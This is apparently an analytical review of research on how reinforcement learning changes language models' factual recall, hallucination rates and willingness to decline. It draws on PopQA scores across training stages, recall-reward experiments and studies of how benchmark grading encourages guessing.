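They also warn that longer, more detailed answers contain more claims that can be wrong, which may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produced more hallucinations than selected non-reasoning models in tests of long answers.

### Scores after each training stage

Some developers publish a model's scores after every stage of training. These scores provide the closest thing to a matched comparison, because the models before and after reinforcement learning share all earlier training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, gives such scores for PopQA, a test of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) also gives them for a model with 405 billion parameters. All these models learned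 first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards.

| PopQA score after | Examples | Pairs | Rewards | Change in last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 33.1% | 37.0% | 31.9% | −5.1 |
| The same run, continued | | | 30.9% | −6.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% | −1.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7% | 28.5% | 25.0% | −3.5 |
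| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% | −6.6 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.5% | +0.1 |

The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The last stage of training used 104,869 prompts for the Think models, about half of them mathematics and code. The rest asked the model to follow precise instructions, such as a length limit, or to hold a general conversation. The Instruct models were trained on 171,950 prompts in similar proportions. Another language model scored the conversations, so some of the rewards were based on judgments of quality. Tülu 3's published training sets for this stage are narrower, consisting of grade-school math problems, the MATH problems and instructions that a program can check.

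The declines in the Olmo models are much too large to be noise in the test. When the developers tested the same model repeatedly, its PopQA scores typically varied by about 0.16 points. That figure doesn't cover the variation between training runs, which could be larger. The declines also don't correspond to the models' gains in math. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and Tülu 3 405B both gained between 7 and 8 points on MATH, but the Olmo model lost 6.6 points on PopQA while the Tülu model lost none.

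Several details suggest that training changed how the Olmo models answer more than what they know. Just before reinforcement learning, training on pairs had raised all four scores by 4 to 5 points. It probably didn't do this by teaching the models obscure facts, since the developers had filtered out training text that matched the test questions. Reinforcement learning then largely reversed the change, leaving final scores between 2.4 points lower and 2.9 points higher than those after the first stage.

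The developers first stopped training the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300. In the extra 1,550 steps, its score on a test of unfamiliar instructions rose by 20 points, while its PopQA score fell by only one more point. This fits an early change in the style of answers better than a steady overwriting of facts. We would expect steady overwriting to do much more damage in a run three times as long, particularly as this recipe omits the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

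Response style could affect PopQA scores because of how answers are graded. *Olmo 3* gives "EM Recall" as the method of extracting answers for PopQA, which suggests that a response counts as right if it contains the expected answer anywhere. A longer response that mentions several candidates would then be more likely to count as right. In the last stage, the three models with the largest PopQA losses also scored lower on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational responses, while Think 7B improved on it. Four models are too few to establish a connection. But Tülu 3's flat scores fit the same explanation, because its PopQA prompts included three worked examples showing what form the answer should take, while the Olmo prompts included none.

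Scores on MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, fell by one point for Instruct 32B, stayed level for Instruct 7B and rose for the other two. These scores make a general loss of knowledge unlikely, but they don't rule out some loss of obscure facts, which MMLU hardly tests.

The Think 32B results come close to the criterion that Yu and colleagues propose. Between the end of training on pairs and the end of the longer run, the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70.7% to 78.1%, while PopQA fell from 37.0% to 30.9%. The starting model, the questions and the grading were the same. However, PopQA accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, so factual reliability could have fallen by less than accuracy, or even improved. Half the prompts also came from outside mathematics and code, so the loss may be unrelated to learning to reason.

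### Thinking can recover facts and invent them

The largest drop in the Olmo scores occurred in a training step that didn't use reinforcement learning. The developers built the Instruct models by taking the Think models after their first stage of training and training them further on examples without the long reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the PopQA score fell from 33.1% to 23.7%. Some of this drop may be damage from the extra training, but some probably occurred because the model no longer thinks before answering.

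*Thinking to Recall* isolates that effect by comparing the same models with thinking switched on and off, so the weights are identical. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B two sets of 1,000 factual questions, sampling 100 answers per question in each mode. Thinking raised pass@k for every model at every k, often by more at large k. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA, it nearly doubled the score. Most of the questions needed no multi-step inference, and those labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more.

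One reason is that more tokens allow more computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, although the filler contained no information. A single copy of the sentence helped less. The benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank, and never matched that of real reasoning.

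The other reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from that reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. It again answered correctly. When given meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

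Thinking mostly helps with facts that a model has stored but cannot recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40 to 65% of these facts, but only 5 to 15% of facts the model had not stored. When a fact is missing, the model can still produce related statements and a plausible candidate, but it has no stored fact to recall.

The related statements may also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of attempts reached the right answer when all their facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

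Harder questions would produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted the success rate of attempts with false facts against that of attempts without them, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They take slopes below 1 as evidence that false facts lower the success rate. But random error in the rates on the horizontal axis also flattens such a line, and some rates were based on as few as ten attempts. Yu and colleagues also object that nobody inserted the false facts, so the model's uncertainty on an attempt could have caused both the false facts and the wrong answer. False facts probably lower the success rate somewhat, but these figures don't establish by how much.

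Thinking can therefore increase both right and wrong answers. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It can recall 40 of the facts directly, stores another 30 that it can't recall without thinking, and lacks the remaining 30. Without thinking, it answers 40 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 15 and declines 45. If thinking lets it answer correctly on half the stored facts and a tenth of the missing ones, its right answers rise to 58. But thinking also produces a plausible answer to many of the other 42 questions. If the model now declines only 12 of them, its wrong answers double to 30.

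These invented numbers closely resemble the change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA. There is good evidence for the first half of the explanation, but the second half, that thinking makes a model more willing to answer, is less certain. Yu and colleagues report that giving a given model more time to think did not consistently raise or lower its accuracy or hallucination, and that the effect depended partly on the model's willingness to answer.

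Reinforcement learning may be partly responsible for the recovered facts if it taught the model to think at length. But a model can gain from thinking without that training. Calderon and colleagues got similar behaviour from models not trained to think, by prompting them to reason step by step.

### Old errors, new errors or more answers?

Like the benchmark scores that Shenfeld and colleagues used, these totals can hide corrections and new failures that cancel out. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B's drop of 6.6 points means that at least 6.6% of the questions went from right to not right.

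Even so, the total scores suggest that reinforcement learning did not reliably correct facts that its tasks never used. Before the last stage, the models got between 45% and 79% of PopQA questions wrong, so reliable correction should have raised their scores, but none rose by more than a tenth of a point. New failures matched or outnumbered any corrections, so most old errors probably persisted.

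Models fail in new ways after training to reason, but there is little evidence that these failures reflect new false beliefs. In the Olmo models, the pattern across training stages suggests that the failures come from how the models answer. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, some failures come from reasoning that loops or doesn't match the final answer. The simplest explanation for o3's extra wrong answers is that it attempted questions o1 would have declined. A user sees a false statement in each case, but the remedies differ. A model that guesses too readily needs to learn when to decline, while one that can't retrieve a stored fact needs practice in recall.

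The Olmo runs included little such practice. Only about 7% of their prompts were college-level exam questions with known answers.

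## What happens when the reward is for recalling facts?

Training on mathematics and code gives a model little practice in recalling facts. Three groups of researchers have instead rewarded models for answering factual questions, then tested them on other questions. The models correctly answered many questions they had previously got wrong, including questions about facts that no reward had depended on. This is the strongest evidence that outcome-based reinforcement learning can correct knowledge that its tasks never use.

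### Practice on some facts improves recall of others

Yang and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions that need no inference, such as when the Titanic sank. They prompted the models to reply with a single entity, which left no room for reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each reply with the reference answer and gave the reply a reward of 1 or 0. The training used GRPO, with five attempts per question and eight passes through up to 10,000 questions.

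The questions came from TriviaQA, PopQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The researchers removed every test question about the same fact as a training question, using software to find similar pairs and a language model to judge them. For example, if the training set included "When did the Titanic go down?", the test set could not include "In what year did the RMS Titanic sink?"

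| Accuracy before and after | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.54% to 69.89% | 30.15% to 46.39% | 23.52% to 31.44% | 5.43% to 4.74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.86% to 65.85% | 22.79% to 36.91% | 21.07% to 27.48% | 3.56% to 4.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.39% to 59.94% | 21.42% to 34.12% | 16.96% to 22.27% | 4.15% to 3.88% |

On Natural Questions, the Llama model went from 995 to 1,531 right answers out of 3,300. On SimpleQA, it answered 15 fewer questions correctly out of 2,192, while the OLMo model answered 17 more and the Qwen model 6 fewer. Changes that small could easily be chance.

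The models answered by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. To raise the score, training had to make right answers more probable than wrong ones that had previously ranked higher. Only increasing the probability of the answers already ranked first would have left the greedy answers unchanged.

The result held under several variations. Another reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, gave similar gains. Training on one set of questions also improved accuracy on the others, except where SimpleQA was involved. Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters all gained 13 to 17 points on Natural Questions, so larger models gained about as much as smaller ones. This fits a finding by Calderon and colleagues that larger models store more facts but aren't necessarily better at recalling them.

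### Which wrong answers become right?

To see which errors the training corrected, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the untrained models, then looked at the questions that greedy decoding had got wrong. When the right answer had appeared in at least 65 samples, the trained model got the question right about 84% of the time. This rate was about 52% when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and still 6 to 13% when it had never appeared.

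An answer that never appears in 128 samples may still be in the weights. If the model gives it with probability q, the chance that all 128 samples miss it is (1 − q)¹²⁸, or about 53% when q is 0.5%. The table also shows the chance that the answer appears at least once in the 40 attempts at each training question, if q stays the same.

| Probability of the right answer | Missed in all 128 samples | Appears in 40 attempts |
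|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 55% |
| 1% | 28% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 4% |

Some of these repairs may only be changes in phrasing. In a check of the judge against human graders, the humans accepted 56 answers from untrained models, and the judge rejected 11 of those. A model that always phrased a correct answer in a way the judge rejected would score 0 out of 128. If its phrasing then changed, it would appear to have recovered the fact.

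The pass@k results also indicate that the untrained models could already produce most of the facts that training made easier to recall. With one or two samples, the trained models did as well on Natural Questions as the untrained models did with 16 or 32, and by 256 samples the gap had narrowed substantially. Some correct answers at 256 samples will be lucky guesses, though, especially when the answer is a year.

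The researchers then looked at which training questions were most useful. They grouped the questions by how often the untrained model got them right and trained on equally large subsets. Training only on questions with no right answer in 128 samples produced 83% of the gain from the full run. Questions with 3 to 64 right answers produced 70%, and those with 65 or more produced 31%. These percentages add up to 184%, so they overlap, and the 83% is not the hardest questions' share of the gain in the full run.

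The model can learn the most from questions it almost never answers correctly, because training includes enough of them to produce some correct answers. The hardest questions made up about 18% of the training data, or roughly 1,800 out of 10,000. If the model had a 0.5% chance of answering each one correctly on each attempt, about 360 groups in the run would include a correct answer. Even at 0.1%, about 70 would. A single correct answer in a group of five has an advantage of 2, and once that answer becomes more likely, the model produces it more often in later passes.

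*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied how rare successes add up, using small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. When the pretraining games rarely showed this switch, the model in most reinforcement learning runs learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups with a successful switch. About 35 such groups gave even odds of learning to switch, and about 80 gave a 90% chance.

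In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training. Its probability of switching to that tool there still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general rule from the other obstacles. Something similar could explain how practice on some facts improves recall of others. But this result comes from a puzzle world where the alternative tool was always beside the obstacle. A general habit of searching memory can help a model recall a chemist's birthplace only if its weights store that fact.

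### How much of the gain is better recall?

A model can also score higher by phrasing its answers better, declining fewer questions, or learning what kind of answer is expected for a set of questions.

Phrasing probably accounts for some of the gain that Yang and colleagues measured. Human graders checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The humans accepted 56 and then 64, a gain of 8, while the judge accepted 45 and then 59, a gain of 14. The judge was too strict, especially before training, when it rejected 11 answers that the humans accepted, compared with 5 after training. It never accepted an answer that the humans rejected. These samples are too small to show how much of the 16-point gain on Natural Questions came from phrasing.

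Phrasing had a much larger effect in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, where Melody Ma and John Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. The model could reason before it answered. A reply earned full reward if it exactly matched a reference answer and half if it only contained one. For testing, the researchers also used a looser measure, in which another model extracted a single answer from the reply, and the reply counted as correct if that answer contained a reference answer.

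| | Exact match | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% to 63.6% | 60.1% to 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% to 18.2% | 30.7% to 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% to 17.0% | 25.5% to 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% to 3.3% | 3.5% to 4.1% |

About 17 points of the 27-point gain in exact matches on TriviaQA disappear under the looser measure, so most of the gain came from learning to give the answer in the expected form. The remaining gains are better evidence of recall, but they are much smaller on the question sets that the model had not trained on, and the gain on SimpleQA is not statistically significant.

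Declining less often is harder to rule out as an explanation. Refusals and wrong answers both receive no reward, so this kind of training gives a model no reason to decline. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't separate refusals from wrong answers. But if the Llama model, after training, answered the Natural Questions it had previously declined with its new overall accuracy of 46%, it would have had to decline about a third of all the questions before training to explain the whole gain. That would be surprising with a prompt that demands a single entity.

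Yang and colleagues trained the same models to reproduce the reference answers, which show what kind of answer each set of questions requires. This supervised training is a useful check on what a model can learn from the form of the questions.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Natural Questions, supervised | Natural Questions, rewards | PopQA, supervised | PopQA, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | +16.2 | +6.0 | +7.9 |
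| OLMo-2-7B | +2.6 | +14.1 | +4.7 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.3 | +12.7 | +5.1 | +5.3 |

On PopQA, supervised training achieved most of the gain from reinforcement learning. PopQA asks about a small number of relations, such as a film's director or a song's genre, so a model can improve by learning which answers are common for each. Removing duplicate facts doesn't prevent this, because the test set keeps questions that share an answer with a training question but ask about something else. On Natural Questions, supervised training helped little, so learning common answers is a poor explanation of the gain from reinforcement learning there.

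When the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, the gains on Natural Questions shrank to between 1.4 and 3.7 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, but their best training questions had even sparser rewards, at least at the start. A better explanation may be that exact matching penalises true answers worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "J.K. Rowling", a model that answers "Joanne Rowling" gets the same reward as one that names another author. The model would then learn about wording and much less about which answers are true.

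Better phrasing and better guesses about what kind of answer is expected probably explain part of these gains, and perhaps most of the gain on PopQA. On Natural Questions, a substantial improvement in recall is still the most likely explanation.

### Does training on mathematics improve recall too?

If training on mathematics and code already taught models to recall facts well, practising recall directly should add little. Ma and Hewitt prompted four reasoning models to think step by step, which raised their scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by an average of 0.8 points. The same prompt slightly lowered three of the models' scores on MATH. Ma and Hewitt infer that training had optimised the models' reasoning for mathematics but not for recall.

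The effect of the prompt is weak evidence because it is small and the fourth model, GPT-5.2, also improved on mathematics. The gains from training on TriviaQA are more convincing. GPT-OSS-20B was already a reasoning model, yet this training still added about 10 points under the looser measure. Its reasoning grew only from an average of 94 tokens to 107. Where it corrected an earlier mistake, it often reached the answer sooner instead of reasoning more deeply.

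In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of ordinary reasoning training. They compared eight released reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.3% on PopQA, compared with 43.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test of medical codes, R1 scored 77.8% and V3 54.1%.

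A more detailed prompt closed much of the gap between V3 and R1. For medical codes, the prompt included an instruction to recall where each code sits in the classification before choosing. Asked directly about code 57.95, V3 chose a treatment for pressure in the eye. With the more detailed prompt, it recalled that category 57 covers operations on the bladder and correctly chose the replacement of a urinary catheter. V3's overall score on the medical test rose to 71.7%, compared with 79.2% for R1 with the same prompt. On PopQA, both models scored 56.9% with the more detailed prompt.

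This is good evidence that V3 held many facts it did not state when asked directly, but it is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does. The reasoning models think before they answer even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so the direct comparison is between a model that thinks and one that doesn't. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the two versions are modes of a single model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the released models differ in several stages of training and that these comparisons do not isolate reinforcement learning.

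Thinking seems to help most when the path to an answer is long. Zhang and colleagues gave V3 and R1 pairs of patent codes, asked for the closest category that contains both, and scored how well each model recalled the path up the classification. On the shortest paths, which had two steps, V3 scored 0.865 out of 1 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 scored higher than V3 from four steps onward, with a lead of 0.107 at six steps. There were only 20 questions at each length, but a second classification showed the same reversal.

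### Training on rare facts, testing on frequent ones

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-8B-Instruct and a larger model. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appear near each other in Dolma, a large open corpus. From the questions that the model had failed three times, they trained on 731 whose subject and answer never appear together and tested on 208 whose subject and answer appear together more than 100 times. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while the test questions asked about other relations, such as composers, fathers and capitals.

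After GRPO, the smaller model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, up from 0%. Supervised training on the same facts reached 0.96%. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, answered 7.05% correctly after GRPO and 0.64% after supervised training. Zhang and colleagues then varied the smaller model's training to find out which part of the method mattered.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
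|---|---|
| Reference answers (supervised) | 0.96% |
| The model's own right answers, collected once | 2.40% |
| The model's own right answers, collected anew for each batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, attempts collected once | 3.37% |
| GRPO, attempts collected anew for each pass | 7.69% |
| GRPO, attempts collected anew for each update | 10.1% |

Training the model on fresh attempts of its own mattered most. With fresh attempts, penalizing wrong answers added almost nothing. Yang and colleagues found otherwise. In their tests, training on right answers alone raised the Llama model to only 36.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. But they collected new answers only once per pass and kept one right answer per question, so their version of training on right answers may have been weaker.

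The starting score of 0% exaggerates the gain. The researchers chose questions that the model had failed three times, but a model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time will miss it three times in a row about half the time. The model would therefore have answered some of these questions correctly on a fourth try without any training. The weaker methods in the table scored between 1% and 3.4% on the same questions, which gives a rough idea of how many. GRPO with fresh attempts beat GRPO with old ones by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.1), which is a fairer estimate of the effect.

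Guessing may account for some of that. The 10.1% amounts to 21 questions, and 25 of the test questions ask for an occupation, religion, sport or country, where a sensible guess is often right. The training may also have encouraged guessing. Only right answers earned a reward, and if the model had never seen the training facts, it could have earned one only by luck. Lucky guesses are common for genres, which made up 161 of the 731 questions. The reward also accepted any reply that contained a right answer, so naming several candidates improved the model's chances.

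Zhang and colleagues point out that the counts are also only a proxy for what the model had seen. Dolma is not Qwen3's training corpus, and two names can appear near each other without the text stating how they are related.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for evidence in a model's internal vectors that training leaves stored facts unchanged. They gave Qwen2.5-32B and its later versions 100 questions about medical codes and 100 statements of the answers, then compared the resulting vectors. Between the base model and the reasoning version, the average similarity was 0.950 for questions and 0.961 for statements, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They conclude that training mainly changes how a model processes questions and leaves its representations of facts intact.

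The measurements don't support a conclusion that strong. The difference is small, and the instruction-tuned version shows nearly the same difference (0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements). Each statement also contains the answer, so a model could process "code 87.15 is contrast radiogram of sinus" the same way before and after training even if its weights had never stored that fact.

The evidence for latent facts therefore comes mainly from Yang and colleagues' experiment, with support from the other two. Rewarding a model for recall makes it better at stating facts it already held, including facts the reward didn't cover. Calderon and colleagues' test, which checks whether a model can complete the original Wikipedia passage, could strengthen this evidence if it were run before and after training, because it would show how many of the corrected answers were already stored in the weights.

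### Missing facts

This kind of training stops working on SimpleQA, where scores stayed flat. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, because the untrained models answered only about 4 to 5% of the questions correctly. But in their other experiments, questions with a much lower success rate were the most useful. Training on the other question sets, where rewards were plentiful, did not help with SimpleQA either. The simplest explanation is that models of this size lack most of the facts SimpleQA tests, and practice in recall can't supply them.

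The limit probably depends on the model. Since larger models store more facts, rewards for recall might raise their SimpleQA scores.

Other kinds of training can supply a missing fact, because they show the model the answer. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Before training, the model answered about 4% of questions on such facts correctly, so it had almost nothing to recall.

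The results depended heavily on how the facts were presented. In one version, the model trained on the same statement in two formats. It could then repeat the fact but often failed to use it, for example when asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. In the other version, the model trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. After training on all twenty facts, the model given repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model given varied examples.

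The loss came from the training on later facts. In a separate test, the researchers taught a fact with either varied examples or repeated statements, then taught ten more facts in either style. Accuracy on the original fact was 44 to 48% when the later facts came with varied examples and 8 to 9% when they came as repeated statements. The style used for the original fact made no clear difference. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, which may partly explain the lower accuracy.

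Many of the lost facts had become latent. In the repeated-statement runs, the researchers picked out facts for which the model now failed every question. When the model first learned each fact, the log-probability it gave to a plain statement of that fact had risen, and a median of 69% of that rise remained. The model's wrong answers usually came from a later fact. Rewards for recall might bring such facts back, though no one has tried this combination.

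Using supervised training to teach the model twenty facts with varied examples also lowered its score on a small set of unrelated problems from 81.0% to 62.3%. Supervised training can add facts that a model lacks, but in Yang and colleagues' experiment it did little to improve recall of Natural Questions facts that the model wasn't trained on. Reinforcement learning improved recall of such facts but showed no sign of adding any that were missing.

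### Entrenched errors

Rewarding models for recalling facts corrects few entrenched errors. Yang and colleagues' trained models still failed 87 to 94% of the questions for which the right answer had not appeared in 128 samples. Some of these questions involve entrenched errors and others involve missing facts, and no experiment has separated the two by tracking well-known misconceptions through this kind of training.

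An entrenched error can persist even when the training questions cover it, because the model may never produce the right answer. Practice on other questions could make that answer either more or less likely. In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, when the right switch was too rare for a run to learn, training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half. More attempts helped in some of these cases. With four or eight times as many, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

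Supervised training is more direct, because it doesn't depend on the model producing the right answer first. The model learned O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts even though most of them conflicted with what it had learned about the world. The varied examples included some that contrasted the new fact with the usual belief.

Rewarding recall can even strengthen errors if the model reasons before it answers. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that 25% to 55% of the sentences in models' reasoning on knowledge questions contained false statements. After reinforcement learning, the models gave these statements a markedly higher probability, while the probability of facts held out of the training hardly changed. The increase was largest on hard questions, and it was just as large for false statements that the model retracted later in its reasoning.

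This fits how GRPO assigns credit. When only one sampled answer to a hard question is correct, every sentence in that answer gets the same large advantage. If a false statement about a related king helps the model reach the right king, training reinforces that statement. Even if the model retracts the statement later in the answer, the update makes both the statement and the retraction more likely.

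Yang and colleagues' models avoided the problem because they gave only the final answer, which the judge checked. For models that reason first, checking the intermediate facts as well might help. *Thinking to Recall* improved accuracy by prioritizing attempts whose factual statements were all true. Adding that check to the reward would make the reward depend on the intermediate facts too, but it would require verifying every statement.

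## Can rewards teach a model to admit what it does not know?

Practicing recall can't teach a model a fact that its weights don't contain. But the model can stop stating a falsehood by declining to answer, even if it never learns the truth. This is also how later training can bring a model's error rate below the minimum that a base model has because it saw some facts only once in training.

Correcting a belief and withholding it are easy to confuse because both reduce the number of false statements a user reads. We can distinguish them by counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Training corrects a belief when a question moves from wrong to right, and withholds it when the question moves from wrong to declined. For example, a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong can halve its false statements by declining 30 of the 60, even if its beliefs about those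 30 haven't changed.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing that remains after later training to how people grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Any guess that has a chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than declining to answer, even a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains some falsehoods.

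Outcome-based reinforcement learning on mathematics and code also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If three of eight rollouts in a GRPO group are right, a rollout that ends in "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.77, and the update makes it less likely. These updates add up because declining always forfeits the reward, whereas calling Fermat a monk doesn't affect the reward on a number theory problem, so the updates that make that word more likely cancel out those that make it less likely.

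A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, then answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). Take a model that is 60% sure a certain bridge opened in 1931.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score for answering "1931" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
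| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With a penalty of 1 the model should answer, and with a penalty of 3 it should decline. The rule extends to any three rewards. Answering pays when p exceeds

p* = (R_declined − R_wrong) / (R_right − R_wrong)

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, traces this threshold to work by Chow in 1970. The threshold shows how confident a model must be before any given abstention reward favors answering, whether or not the reward's designers chose that level deliberately.

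Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

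An instruction can't add a fact to the weights, so this clearly shows that a model's willingness to answer can change without a change in what it knows. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is an example in the other direction. It often declines to answer, so its ordinary SimpleQA accuracy is slightly lower than that of o4-mini, which almost never declines. When the question states the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini.

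### Mathematics training erodes the habit of declining

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how training on answerable problems affects a model's willingness to admit that it doesn't know, in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained two base models and two instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but only correct answers earned a reward.

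They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. The first contains word problems that people wrote with necessary information missing. The second contains competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini altered, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. The third, SelfAware, contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

Refusals were already uncommon, and they fell in every model on every set, in some cases by more than 80%. The instruction-tuned Qwen model, for example, went from refusing 30% of the unanswerable word problems to 8%.

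The SelfAware result is the most relevant to factual knowledge because the training contained only mathematics. Nobody knows where all aliens are located, so no model can have forgotten it. If models respond differently to such a question after training, their willingness to answer must have changed. The experiment shows that mathematics training can change a model's willingness to answer questions far from mathematics, though it did not track knowledge of ordinary facts.

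Ravikumar summarises similar results for tool use from Yin and colleagues (2026), who gave models requests that needed a tool when no tool, or only an irrelevant one, was available. For example, a model with no clock might be asked for the current time in a small town, and it should say that it can't find out. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K word problems, which involve no tools, models were more likely to call tools they didn't have, and this tendency rose along with reward.

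Ravikumar thinks the model learned on arithmetic to always give an answer, and then did so everywhere. That is plausible, and o3 was similarly ready to attempt PersonQA questions that o1 would have declined. But changed weights may not be the whole cause, because Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they only prompted a model to reason, without training it. They also found that the training disturbed internal representations related to tool reliability but left those for general reasoning stable, so a habit of answering may not be the only thing that changed.

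Ravikumar reports that training models to reason also reduced abstention by an average of 24% on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), though the average covers only two pairs of models.

### Impossible questions and unknown facts

Shi and colleagues also tried a simple fix, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for saying "I don't know" to those. The table compares refusal rates after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

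| Refusals, ordinary training and mixture | Word problems | SelfAware | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 1%, 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 2%, 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 0%, 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 0%, 1% |

In the three larger models, this raised refusals well above their level before any reinforcement learning, more than restoring what training had eroded. The instruction-tuned Qwen model went from refusing 30% of the unanswerable word problems to refusing 85%. The smallest model learned little from a 10% share of unanswerable problems and needed about 30%. Accuracy in mathematics fell modestly. The instruction-tuned Qwen model dropped from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a 2023 competition. Flaws in the training data may explain some of that drop, since a manual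 check found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

No right answers were available on the three test sets, so this repair could only reduce wrong answers. More importantly, Shi and colleagues did not test the model on factual questions that do have answers. A model that refuses 99% of SelfAware's impossible questions might recognise them as impossible, or might have started refusing factual questions in general.

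A question nobody can answer is also different from a question like Kalai's birthday, which has an answer that a model may not know. On answerable problems, the mixture still gave no reward for "I don't know", so the model had no incentive to decline a question when the fact was missing from its weights.

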